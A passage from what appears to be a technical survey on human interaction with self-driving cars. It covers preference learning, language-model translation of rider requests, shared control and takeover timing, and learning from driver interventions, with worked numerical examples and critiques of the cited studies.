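| Both types prefer the slower plan | 73% | 73% | 0 bits |
| The types differ mildly | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| The types differ strongly | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

The first comparison is useless, even though most people would answer it readily. A strong contrast gives about three times as much information as a mild one, but the car may have to drive in a way this passenger dislikes to get it. Repeating a question also gives less information each time. Once the software is 88% sure, the mild comparison gives only 0.07 bits.

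Thompson sampling puts more weight on giving the passenger a good ride while learning. The software draws one possible set of utilities at random, weighted by current probabilities, and tries the best plan for that set. If "cautious" has a probability of 88%, it would try the slower plan 88% of the time and the faster one 12% of the time. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers both methods in a toolbox for tuning robots. It recommends Thompson sampling for finding settings a person likes, and information gain for learning how their preferences vary across all the settings.

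*POLAR* also accepts suggestions ("I would prefer a faster gait") and ratings on an ordered scale. Tucker and colleagues assign more noise to suggestions than to choices, and the most noise to ratings. They give the example of a person walking in a powered exoskeleton who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. Similarly, a passenger who asks a car to go faster may be uncomfortable at the next bend.

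Pairwise choices can show that a passenger prefers one plan to another, but even a thousand of them can't show whether either plan is acceptable. This matters for safety, and the software needs another source of information to determine it. Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' utilities, so adding 10 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Tuning a safety filter from comparisons

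Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, add that source by asking for a second kind of feedback. They tuned the settings of a safety filter built on a control barrier function, the margin-limiting rule described earlier, for a four-legged robot. Such filters need allowances for sensor error, outside disturbances and other faults. If engineers set every allowance for the worst case, the robot barely moves, so experts usually adjust them by feel. Cosner and colleagues replace much of that work with a loop:

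1. Run a few combinations of settings on the robot.
2. Ask a person which run they preferred, and have them label each run "safe" or "unsafe".
3. Update the estimated utility of the settings, on the assumption that similar settings have similar utilities.
4. Draw a random line through the best combination so far, and consider only the settings near that line and those already tried. This keeps the computation manageable when there are many settings.
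5. Drop the settings that look unsafe, choose the next ones by Thompson sampling and repeat.

In the fifth step, a setting stays in play if

estimated utility + λ × uncertainty > safety threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0 and an untried setting has an estimated utility of −0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the sum is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot may try the setting even though the best guess is that a person would call it unsafe. With λ = 0, the software drops the setting. With a negative λ, it also drops settings that look safe but have high uncertainty. In 50 simulated learning runs with an artificial utility function, the safety test reduced the number of unsafe settings tried and had little effect on how close the software came to the best setting. Cosner and colleagues then used the method on the robot in simulation, in a laboratory and outdoors, and report that the robot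 operated both safely and well.

"Safety-aware" learning is less strict than earlier safe-exploration algorithms, which guarantee that the robot never tries a setting below the safety threshold. Cosner and colleagues consider that guarantee too restrictive and treat an "unsafe" setting as undesirable rather than catastrophic. They can do this because the barrier filter keeps running while the person's feedback changes its settings.

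The filter's guarantee still holds after tuning, but in a weaker form. Under disturbances up to a given size, the safety margin *h* can fall below zero, but only by a bounded amount that depends on the settings. If the bound is 0.2 m, the robot may come 0.2 m closer to an obstacle than the nominal limit, and a designer can compensate by adding 0.2 m to the limit. The person comparing the runs is therefore also helping to choose the size of this bound. However, if tuning makes the allowance for sensor error smaller than the real error, the proof no longer applies, even if the person prefers those settings.

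A further weakness of the utility model is that it places performance and safety on one scale, where "unsafe" means a utility below the threshold. Each time a setting wins a comparison, its estimated utility rises, and so does its chance of being classed as safe. A person who enjoys a fast setting and does not notice its thin safety margin will therefore push it over the threshold. Someone standing beside a walking robot can see a near miss, but a passenger looking at a phone may not. For road vehicles, designers should set the safety threshold from measured margins and use comparisons only to choose among the settings that pass.

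### From "too fast" to a parameter

Making a spoken request is quicker than answering a series of comparisons, and people seem to want this kind of control. *Adaptive Modeling of User Preferences for Self-Driving Behaviors* reports strong demand for customisable driving in a North American survey. AInauten's *Self-Driving Cars Could Someday Take Requests*, which summarises IEEE coverage from August 2026, describes a motion planner that drives more gently or speeds up on request, and compares this to backseat driving.

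*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner of this kind. A language model receives the passenger's request and a description of the scene, and outputs new parameters for the planner's cost function. The planner then samples many possible control sequences and favors those with lower costs. The language model affects the steering only by changing the cost function.

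*Drive My Way* (2026) shows that translating an instruction can mean setting a single number. Its training reward for speed is e^(−*a* × |*v* − preferred speed|), where *v* is the car's speed and the instruction sets the preferred speed. If *a* is 0.5 and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, an instruction of "too fast" that lowers the preferred speed from 15 to 12 m/s cuts the reward for staying at 15 from 1 to 0.22, so the car learns to slow down. The speed reward also falls when the car drives slower than 12 m/s, so other parts of the reward have to make it worthwhile to slow down for a pedestrian.

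A spoken request such as "too fast" gives the direction of the change but not its size, so somebody has to decide whether to slow down by 1 m/s or 5 m/s. A change in speed also doesn't come with a statement about risk. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, try to provide a statement about risk for a car that has to stay in its lane on a slippery road.

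The system has two loops. In the slow loop, a language model converts the rider's words into a definition of the safe region and a starting estimate of the road's friction. In the fast loop, a controller chooses steering and torque under a safety condition. After a run, the language model uses the recorded data and the rider's next comment to revise its output.

The safe region depends on how far the car may stray from the centre line:

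φ = 1 − (distance from centre / permitted distance)²

The car is in the safe region while φ is at least zero. If the language model responds to "too fast" by cutting the permitted distance from 5 to 3, a car at a distance of 4 goes from inside the region (φ = 0.36) to outside it (φ = −0.78). The controller can no longer rely on that space, so the car tends to drive more slowly and closer to the centre. The language model only has to describe where the car may be, not write a barrier function. Wang and colleagues point out that two barrier functions for the same safe region can produce very different driving.

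### The probability that the certificate protects

The fast loop estimates *P*, the probability that the car will stay in the safe region over a chosen period. The target in the main tests was 0.9. At every step, the command must satisfy

expected next *P* ≥ *P* − *k* × (*P* − 0.9)

where *k* is between 0 and 1. This resembles a barrier condition applied to a probability instead of a distance. If *P* is 0.98 and *k* is 0.25, the surplus over the target is 0.08 and the controller may use up 0.02 of it, which leaves 0.96. At 0.9 the expected value may not fall at all. If the car starts above the target and a suitable command exists at every step, the expected value of *P* stays at or above 0.9. The planner needs to check only one step ahead, which saves computation.

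That bound applies only to the average, which is still 0.9 if *P* is 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.09 in the tenth. On a public road, a 10% chance of leaving the safe region would be far too high anyway, so the method would need a much smaller ε, the permitted probability of failure.

The rider's words also affect the permitted distance to which the probability applies. Wang and colleagues tested permitted distances of 3, 5 and 10. If these are metres, even the smallest would let the centre of the car enter the next lane on a road with lanes 3.5 m wide. A car with a 90% chance of staying within 10 m is much less safe than one with a 90% chance of staying within 3 m, although both satisfy the certificate. The company therefore has to fix the largest permitted distance before the language model processes a request.

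In simulations of an icy road, the certificate kept the measured safety probability above 0.9 even when the planner planned only 10 steps ahead, while two earlier controllers needed 20 steps to keep the car in its lane. Across a wider set of roads, sensor noise levels and permitted distances, the certificate gave higher safety than those controllers at a similar average speed.

Wang and colleagues then used three language models from 2024 and 2025, with rider instructions for an aggressive ride first and a conservative one second.

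| Language model | Change in average speed | Change in distance from centre | Safety rate, aggressive ride | Safety rate, conservative ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −5% | −29% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −18% | −57% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | −16% | −51% | 100% | 100% |

All three moved the driving in the requested direction, but the same request had more than three times the effect on speed with Gemini as with GPT-4o-mini. Changing a fleet's language model may therefore change how its cars drive, even if the planner stays the same. One possible reason for the unexpected drop to 96% on a conservative ride is that a narrower safe region is harder to stay inside, so a more careful drive can fail more often by its stricter standard.

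In the most instructive test, the rider insisted that an icy road was dry. On the first run, the language models set the starting friction estimate between 0.82 and 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Braking from 8 m/s takes under 4 m at a friction of 0.9 and more than 9 m at 0.35, so the mistake could be dangerous. Friction sensor measurements during the drive brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and the safety rate was between 94% and 100%. Before the second run, the rider repeated the claim, but the models now had data from the first run. Two of them lowered the starting estimate to below 0.6, while DeepSeek lowered it only from 0.90 to 0.84.

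How fast the system can correct a starting estimate based on a rider's remark depends on how much weight it gives that remark. The estimator weights the starting estimate and each measurement by their precision. Suppose the starting estimate is 0.9 and the measurements average 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the starting estimate has the same standard deviation, ten measurements bring it down to 0.40. If its standard deviation is 0.05, ten measurements bring it down only to 0.78. Wang and colleagues included both of these standard deviations among the values they tried. The system should therefore assign a wide uncertainty to a rider's remark about the road, whatever the rider's tone.

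### Checking a translated request before use

*Autoware.Flex* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2024) places the safeguard before the planner instead. The system adds spoken guidance to Autoware, an open-source driving system made of separate modules. A language model first checks whether a remark is about the driving and, if so, translates it into a short program that names a module, a parameter and a new value. A rule base lists the conditions under which the car may apply each change. If no rule matches, the car ignores the request. If the conditions aren't met yet, the software keeps checking for ten seconds and then drops the request. Each change has a time limit, after which the old value returns.

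| Request | Change | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a broken traffic light | Traffic-light recognition off | Stopped, traffic light detected |
| Drive in the leftmost lane | Lane preference: left | Moving below 5 m/s, no obstacle detected |
| Keep further from a pedestrian | Stopping margin: 3 m | Moving below 5 m/s, obstacle detected |
| Pass a traffic cone | Opposite lane permitted | Moving below 5 m/s, obstacle detected |

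Translation was the weak point. On 200 test remarks, 30 of them unrelated to driving, the system was right 87% of the time. If it handled all 30 unrelated remarks correctly, it got about 85% of the real instructions right. It chose the correct module in 95.5% of cases, and most of the remaining errors were in the new value. The reference material matters more here than the language model, since accuracy fell to 32% when Song and colleagues replaced their purpose-built examples with the Autoware manual. Current language models would probably do better on both.

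Processing speed was also a limitation. Deciding whether a remark was relevant took 1.5 seconds on average, before translation began, and a car at 50 km/h travels 21 m in that time. Song and colleagues therefore leave emergencies to the automated system.

In simulation, the car followed three phrasings of the traffic-light request and three of the lane request. In a parking lot, a real vehicle stopped about 3 m from a pedestrian instead of 1 m, used the opposite lane to go around a cone, and waited longer at an obstacle when told to. These tests show that the car can carry out reasonable requests, but not how well the rules stop bad ones, because the car was supposed to accept all nine requests.

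The rules give some reason for concern because they check the state of the car but not whether the rider is right. A car waiting at a working red light is stopped and detects a traffic light, so it meets the printed conditions for ignoring the signal. An impatient rider could get through by saying the light is broken. The rule for using the opposite lane doesn't require that lane to be clear, so avoiding oncoming traffic depends on the rider's judgement and the planner's ordinary checks.

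Song and colleagues check each request against a rule base, while Wang and colleagues use a certificate to limit its consequences. The rule base is easy to inspect and needs no model of the road, but it covers only the cases its designers thought of. The certificate covers any request that changes the safe region or the friction estimate, but it depends on the accuracy of its vehicle model. The two would work well together, with the rules rejecting requests nobody should make and the certificate placing a probability bound on the rest.

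### Vague requests and changing preferences

A passenger who says "too fast" may mean the speed on a straight road, the force in a bend or the distance to the car ahead. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that passengers' instructions measurably changed the paths a driving model planned, and that the effect depended on phrasing, clarity and how well the words matched the scene. Better language models will reduce this ambiguity but cannot remove it, because sometimes the words fit several wishes equally well.

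The car can ask follow-up questions to clarify what a person wants. Basu's dissertation extends pairwise comparisons by asking people which trajectory they prefer and why. In simulations and user studies, the system learned driving preferences more accurately from these richer questions than from comparisons alone, and people trusted it more. If someone says "too fast", the car could ask whether they want a lower cruising speed or a gentler approach to bends, and the answer would be less ambiguous than the original remark.

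Preferences also vary with the road. In the 2018 simulator study, the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred differed significantly between tasks. Suppose a passenger prefers the cautious plan in town and the brisk plan on the motorway, by the same margin. If the software pools an equal number of choices from each road, it will estimate no preference between the plans, and the resulting setting will suit neither road. Basu's dissertation models this variation with a mixture of utility functions and rules for how the surroundings shift the weight between them.

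Mood is harder to account for, since nothing outside the car reveals that a passenger is late. The plain update also responds slowly when preferences change. After 20 choices of the slower plan, it would take 20 choices of the faster one to return to even odds. A designer can discount old evidence by having the software multiply the logarithm of the odds by 0.8 before each new choice. The accumulated evidence then levels off at the equivalent of five choices, and four choices of the faster plan reverse the conclusion. However, the discount also prevents the estimate of anyone's preferences from ever becoming very certain.

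Some preferences change during a single ride. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method for learning how a passenger weighs speed against comfort and motion sickness. Sickness builds up over time, so acceleration at any one moment does not predict it. A passenger who approves of brisk cornering in the first five minutes may regret it after 20, so the planner has to anticipate sickness before the passenger complains.

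### Comfort is weak evidence of safety

Motional, a robotaxi developer, notes that a ride one passenger finds safe and comfortable may feel overly aggressive to another. A smooth ride can also feel safe when it isn't, which is the more dangerous error. In the study of personalised speeds, comfort rose because people perceived the ride as safer, but passengers can report only how safe a ride feels, not how safe it is.

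Suppose one setting has a collision risk of one in 1,000 per left turn and another has a risk of one in 10,000. Over 100 turns, a passenger has a 90% chance of no collision with the first setting and a 99% chance with the second. Nearly everyone would report the same experience of both, although the first is ten times as dangerous. If the riskier setting also waits less, most people will prefer it, and collecting more preferences will only strengthen the software's mistaken estimate that it is better.

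Some measures of success share this problem. Autoware describes Talk2Drive running on a real vehicle, where it adapts the driving to spoken requests and each passenger's earlier rides. An obvious measure of such a system is how often people take over. A lower rate would be good evidence that passengers were more content with the driving. It would be evidence of safety only if they took over whenever there was danger, and a person who finds the ride pleasant may be watching less closely.

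A rider may also be sincere but wrong because they cannot see a hazard. At the left turn, a passenger in the back seat may say "go, it's clear" because the delivery van hides the oncoming motorcycle from them. Designers can reduce this risk by separating remarks about the rider's own experience, such as "too fast", from claims about the world, such as "the road is dry" or "the light is broken". The rider is the best authority on the first kind, but the car should treat the second as one more uncertain measurement to weigh against its sensors. This worked on the icy road because the car kept getting evidence about friction from its tyres. It gets no such evidence about a broken traffic light, so under the rule in *Autoware.Flex* it has only the rider's word.

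## Taking over and sharing control

When a driver makes a spoken request, the software keeps driving. The driver can instead turn the wheel or press a pedal, and designers then have to decide what happens to the commands the software is still producing.

### Four ways to divide control

In a full takeover, the driver's commands immediately replace the software's. How much control the driver takes over depends on the design. In the simulator used in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake pedal ended both automated steering and automated speed control, so a driver who only wanted to slow down also had to steer. A gradual transfer moves authority to the driver over several seconds, while continuous blending mixes the driver's and software's commands throughout the drive. Designers can also add a safety filter that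 limits the driver's commands as well as the software's.

| Design | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | An alert driver has seen something the software missed | The software stops helping even if the driver is not ready |
| Gradual transfer | Planned handovers, such as before a motorway exit | Too slow for an emergency |
| Continuous blending | Small corrections within one manoeuvre | Can turn two good plans into a bad one |
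| Filter on both | Slips, drowsiness, hard physical limits | Can block a correct action when the sensors are wrong |

A filter can protect only against hazards that the car's sensors detect, and sensors on real cars miss some. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewed 323 takeovers on real roads in which a car with driver assistance was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. A filter using those signals might not have braked, and it could have resisted a driver who swerved towards a lane line. Drivers therefore need to be able to overrule the filter with a deliberate action, such as a firm, sustained push on the wheel, but not with a startled twitch.

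### How blending can steer into an obstacle

Blending usually takes a weighted average:

command = (1 − α) × software's command + α × driver's command

Here α is the driver's authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose a large box is lying in the road. The software plans to pass 2 m to the right of its centre, and the driver steers to pass 2 m to the left. Either path is safe, but with α = 0.5 the two commands cancel and the car drives straight at the box.

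Other values of α don't help much. If blending the steering also blends the paths, which is roughly true for small steering angles, the car ends up 2 − 4α metres to the right of the box's centre. If it must be at least 1.5 m from the centre to clear the box, the car hits the box at every α between 0.125 and 0.875. A gradual transfer has to pass through that range. If α rises evenly from 0 to 1 over three seconds, the transfer spends 2.25 seconds at values that would cause a collision if held constant.

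Speed commands can fail in the same way. At the left turn, the driver may accelerate to get across before the oncoming car while the software brakes to stay out of its path. Either could work, but averaging the two commands leaves the car creeping across the oncoming lane.

The remedy is for the driver and the software to agree on a manoeuvre before the system blends their controls. The software lists the options, such as passing the box on the left, passing it on the right or stopping, and uses the driver's first steering movement to judge which one they want. If passing on the left is safe, the software replans to the left, so the system averages two left-hand paths. For example, if the software's path passes 2 m from the box and the driver's passes 2.6 m from it, the blended path passes 2.3 m from it. If the left is unsafe or the driver's intention is unclear, the car brakes. The decision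 needs a deadline, because a car travelling at 15 m/s with the box 45 m ahead needs 14 m to stop at 8 m/s², which leaves about two seconds to decide.

In *A Novel Human-Machine Collaboration Approach for Autonomous Driving with Hand Gesture-based Guidance*, Zhang, Hu and Lv have the human guide the planner with gestures instead of blending human and machine steering. The human marks an obstacle with a fist, points a finger at a destination or traces a path with the forearm. The software projects the gesture onto the road and adds it to the planner's cost function, and the planner does the steering. Because the cost rises near obstacles, a path through one still has a high cost even if it lies halfway between two good paths.

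In simulator tests, gesture guidance reduced jerk by 20% and forearm muscle activity by 22% compared with manual driving, with no significant difference in mental workload or estimated risk. These results support gestures as a workable interface, but the tests did not include blended steering, so they do not measure how many blending failures gestures prevent.

### How long drivers need

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, mostly about Level 3 systems. It defines takeover time as the interval from the system's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake past 10% of its travel. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

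The average response time is a poor basis for design because some drivers take much longer. If the median is 2.3 seconds and the times follow a lognormal distribution with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.6, the mean is 2.75 seconds, close to the reported average. But about 3% of drivers need more than 7 seconds, and 1% more than 9.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the system can no longer drive, and it is often seven seconds. Liang and colleagues propose setting it for each situation as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer to steady the car and carry out the manoeuvre. From budgets recommended in earlier studies, they calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car covers 288 m in those 8.65 seconds, so its sensors or map must reveal the problem at least that far ahead.

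A takeover time budget can be too short or too long. Drivers tend to overreact when they have too little time, but they may ignore a very early request because it can seem like a false alarm. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* uses five seconds, on the grounds that this is enough to start responding without encouraging drivers to rely too much on the system.

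Some cars give far less warning. In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifting out of their lanes issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving them. Hardly anyone could respond in time, so safety depended on the driver noticing the drift unprompted.

### The first seconds at the wheel

Drivers do not have good control of a car as soon as they take over. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, had 15 people take over a simulated car at 60 to 100 km/h and steer around an obstacle. The drivers hardly steered in the first second, oversteered between about two and six seconds, and then became stable. At 80 km/h, a car travels 22 m in one second and 133 m in six.

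Eye and muscle recordings suggest why, showing that drivers began to steer before they had finished looking around. Novices started 2.5 to 3.5 seconds too soon and skilled drivers 1 to 1.5 seconds too soon. Opposing arm muscles also tensed together at first, which stiffens the arms. Muscle control settled after 5.8 to 7.2 seconds in skilled drivers and 9.3 to 10.8 seconds in novices. The exact ranges are uncertain because there were only 15 participants, but in every group muscle control took longer to settle than the average takeover time.

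Taking their hands off the wheel may make it harder for drivers to resume control. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automated steering breaks the usual link between where drivers look and how they steer, and earlier research found that they drove less stably after taking over.

The best recent evidence from real roads comes from Wang and Zhou, who collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. They measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

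These figures do not show that the takeovers made driving more dangerous, because nobody knows what the assistance would have done next. A falling time to collision can even accompany adequate braking. Wang and Zhou show that it starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

(closing speed)² / gap

If a car is closing at 8 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds and the threshold is 3.2 m/s². Suppose the driver brakes at 2 m/s² and the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. The time to collision falls to 2.0 seconds before it recovers, but the car stops closing the gap with 4 m left. The data are stronger evidence that danger often continues after the driver has taken over. In the same 2,031 cases, the conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter had not resolved within five seconds.

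### Distraction depends on the task and the hazard

Liang and colleagues find that secondary tasks, especially mentally demanding ones, tend to lengthen takeover time. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reaches the same conclusion but notes large differences between people. A newer simulator experiment, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), complicates this finding. Drivers took over for a pedestrian or for a crash blocking the road while they talked, did a memory task or did nothing else.

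The type of hazard had the largest effect on how long the takeover manoeuvre lasted. Without a secondary task, the manoeuvre took about 15.1 seconds when the hazard was a pedestrian and 8.6 seconds when it was a crash. The memory task changed the duration by only 0.05 seconds (95% confidence interval from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer).

Using a statistical model, Azimi and colleagues estimate that drivers at the crash scene slowed by a total of about 18 m/s through braking when they had no task, and by 12 to 13 m/s with either task. Distracted drivers may therefore finish the manoeuvre just as quickly but slow down less.

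The experiment is consistent with the reviews, because the length of a manoeuvre is different from the time it takes to begin one. Talking and memorising also leave the eyes and hands free, unlike reading or playing a game on a phone. A driver-monitoring system that checks only whether someone is watching the road could miss the effect on braking.

### How an intervention can reduce safety

An intervention is harmful when the software was already handling the situation and the driver handles it worse. Suppose the software is braking a car from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² for a stopped vehicle, so the car will stop in 33 m. The startled driver taps the brake, which switches the software off. If the driver brakes at only 1 m/s² for the first second and at 6 m/s² after that, the car needs 50 m to stop.

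A driver who intervenes late has no time to correct a mistake. For example, the driver might look up, see brake lights and swerve into another lane without checking it. If the software was about to brake within its own lane, the swerve replaces a minor conflict with a possible side collision.

The danger comes partly from switching off all the automation when the driver first touches the controls. A safer design keeps the software's braking active during the transfer and applies whichever braking command is stronger, the driver's or the software's. Wang and Zhou point to dynamic brake support, which already adds braking when a driver brakes too weakly to avoid a crash, and suggest checking whether it is needed throughout the seconds after a takeover. The driver must still be able to cancel the extra braking, for example by pressing the accelerator firmly, because the software may be braking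 for an object that isn't there.

If the software has missed a hazard, even a clumsy intervention is usually better than none, so designers shouldn't make takeovers difficult in order to prevent bad ones.

### RAIL's risk score

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe RAIL, which blends two software commands and leaves the human outside the average. It computes three warning signals between 0 and 1. The steering signal rises when the car's actual path curves differently from the planned one, the collision signal rises as the time to collision shrinks, and the sensor signal rises when lidar readings look unlike normal ones. RAIL combines them into one score:

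score = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁) × (1 − *w*₂*r*₂) × (1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

Here each *r* is a signal and each *w* is its weight. Several weak warnings can combine into a strong one. If all the weights are 1 and the signals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.685. If the signals are independent probabilities, the score is the probability that at least one warning is genuine.

In their tests, Wasif and colleagues used weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with a threshold of 0.3. With these weights, the same signals score 0.294, just too low to trigger protection. They intend a single strong warning to be enough, but only the collision signal can exceed the threshold alone. A steering or sensor signal of 1, with the others at 0, scores exactly 0.3 and does not exceed it.

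Above the threshold, RAIL selects a protective controller, such as one that limits steering, adds braking or caps the speed. It blends that controller's command with the normal one, giving the protective command more weight as the score rises. Blending is fairly safe here because a mix of gentle and firm braking is moderate braking. The risk-budget monitor described earlier instead switches completely from one filter to another. A human can override RAIL's blended command at any time.

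The table shows results from the MetaDrive simulator. HACO and HAIM-DRL are earlier methods that also learn from human guidance, and SAC is a standard learning algorithm that works without it.

| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Successful test runs | Violations per test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,780 | 83% | 0.87 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.78 |
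| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 30 | 85% | 0.76 |
| RAIL | 30,000 | 29 | 85% | 0.75 |
| Human expert | None | None | 100% | 0.03 |

All three methods with human guidance reached about the same success rate as SAC, but they used 3% of the training steps and had about 1% of the violations. RAIL's lead over HAIM-DRL is too small to mean much. In the CARLA simulator, RAIL completed 41% of runs and HAIM-DRL completed 38%, but RAIL had slightly more violations.

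RAIL's advantage was clearer under simulated cyberattacks. When an attack disturbed the car's control commands, humans had to take over in 37% of runs with RAIL and 74% with HAIM-DRL, and the success rates were 68% and 62%. When an attack falsified sensor readings, the takeover rates were 3% with RAIL and 17% with HAIM-DRL. The abstract of the conference version, *RAIL* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), describes its success rate as expert-level, which seems inconsistent with the 85% and 100% in the table.

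### How interventions train the system

RAIL stores its driving experience and trains on it repeatedly, replaying risky moments and human takeovers more often than ordinary driving. It also penalizes takeovers. When it picks a protective controller, it scores the choice as a success if no human takes over within a set time, then subtracts a small penalty for how much the controller changed the command.

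A takeover can also give the software an example to copy. *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes Hug-DRL, an earlier method that combines human examples with trial and error. People watched a simulated car learn to overtake and took full control by turning the wheel more than five degrees. The software regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

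Hug-DRL compares the estimated future reward of the human's action with that of the action the software would have chosen. If the human's action has the higher estimate, the software learns to copy it, with a weight that grows with the difference. Otherwise, it doesn't copy the action. The weight also shrinks as training goes on. If it shrank by 1% per practice run, for example, it would fall to 37% of its starting value after 100 runs. One risk is that the software's reward estimates are poor early in training, so it may misjudge which human actions are good.

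The experiments had 40 participants, but only ten took part in the main comparison. Their guidance clearly sped up learning. During training, the car lasted an average of 93 steps per run with human guidance (Hug-DRL) and 44 without it. Participants who could intervene in only 30 of every 100 runs got results similar to those of participants who supervised continuously, and they reported a lower workload.

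In new scenarios, Hug-DRL completed every test, while the software trained without a human completed 84.6%. The published percentages are consistent with 26 tests per method, which would mean 26 successes against 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the method needs no particular skill from its human guides. The evidence for this is weak, because the average training reward was better with practised participants (−0.21 against −0.48) and the groups were too small to rule out a real effect of practice.

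Surprise takeovers on the road would be worse training data than the takeovers in Hug-DRL, whose participants were watching for mistakes. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may oversteer for several seconds. A car trained to copy those seconds would learn to oversteer, so a company should discard them or use them only to locate the problem that prompted the takeover.

### What a takeover reveals

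A takeover log records that a driver intervened but not why. Wang and Zhou had to remove 10,240 of their 16,446 takeovers (62%) because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, or because the situation was unclear. Those takeovers could not be used to judge how the assistance handled ordinary lane keeping and following.

| Possible reason | Clue in the recording | Sensible response |
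|---|---|---|
| Software error | Shrinking margin, or an object that the software missed | Correct the behaviour and check the sensors |
| Discomfort | Safe margins but harsh braking or cornering | Adjust the comfort settings |
| Impatience | The car is waiting and the driver accelerates | Check whether the gap was safe before changing anything |
| Habit or route | The driver always takes over at the same exit | Leave the safety settings alone |

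Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to data recorded in the seconds after drivers took over, then used it to predict how a human would have driven just before each takeover. They compared predicted and actual looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 per second by which actual looming exceeded the prediction. Drivers thus tended to take over when the car approached more aggressively than a human would.

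This signal is too weak to classify individual takeovers. A model that already used speed and distance scored 0.756 at distinguishing takeovers from uneventful driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the signal raised the score to 0.765. The signal also cannot separate fear from discomfort, since a fast approach can cause both.

### When learning from takeovers makes a car timid

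Suppose training rewards a completed left turn with 1 point and subtracts 10 for every takeover. Drivers take over in 15% of the turns that the car begins, 5% for safety because the gap was too short and 10% for comfort because the acceleration felt rough. Beginning a turn then earns 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5 points on average, while waiting earns 0 because nobody takes over while the car waits, so the car learns never to turn. If the penalty applied only to safety takeovers, beginning a turn would earn +0.5 points on average and the car would learn to turn. The comfort takeovers are a reason to accelerate more gently rather than to wait longer.

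Impatient drivers have the opposite effect on training. If they took over during 20% of waits, waiting would be worth −2 points, and the car would learn to go even when the gap was too short.

When Wasif and colleagues removed RAIL's penalty for using its protective controllers, RAIL began to overuse them and the car became too timid. Its average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and its success rate from 85% to 74%, while violations per run barely changed (0.75 to 0.72). Wu and colleagues tested two older methods that penalised every human intervention. These completed 65.3% and 76.9% of the tests, compared with 84.6% for training without a human. This is weaker evidence about the effect of penalising takeovers, because with 26 tests each the differences could be chance, and the methods also differed from Hug-DRL in other ways.

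A company can reduce the problem by applying a safety penalty only when measured margins or a review of the video support it. For unclear cases, the car could ask one question at the end of the trip, such as whether the driver felt unsafe, was uncomfortable or was in a hurry, and treat the answer like other preference evidence. The penalty also has to apply to the decision that caused the intervention. Wu and colleagues apply it only to the first moment of an intervention, but at ten control steps a second, a driver who takes a second to react is responding to something the car did ten steps earlier.

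The absence of a takeover is evidence of safety only if the driver was paying attention. RAIL's rule for choosing protective controllers counts no takeover as success even when the driver is distracted, so it would reward the car for near misses that nobody noticed.

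## Asking a remote human for help

With nobody at the wheel to notice a problem and take over, a robotaxi has to detect the problem itself and send a question to a remote helper. Waymo's helpers do not watch its vehicles as they drive, so they never hear about a mistake unless the software registers uncertainty.

### One request from start to finish

The fullest public accounts of this process are letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the process for Aurora's driverless trucks, and executives of May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox describe their companies' versions.

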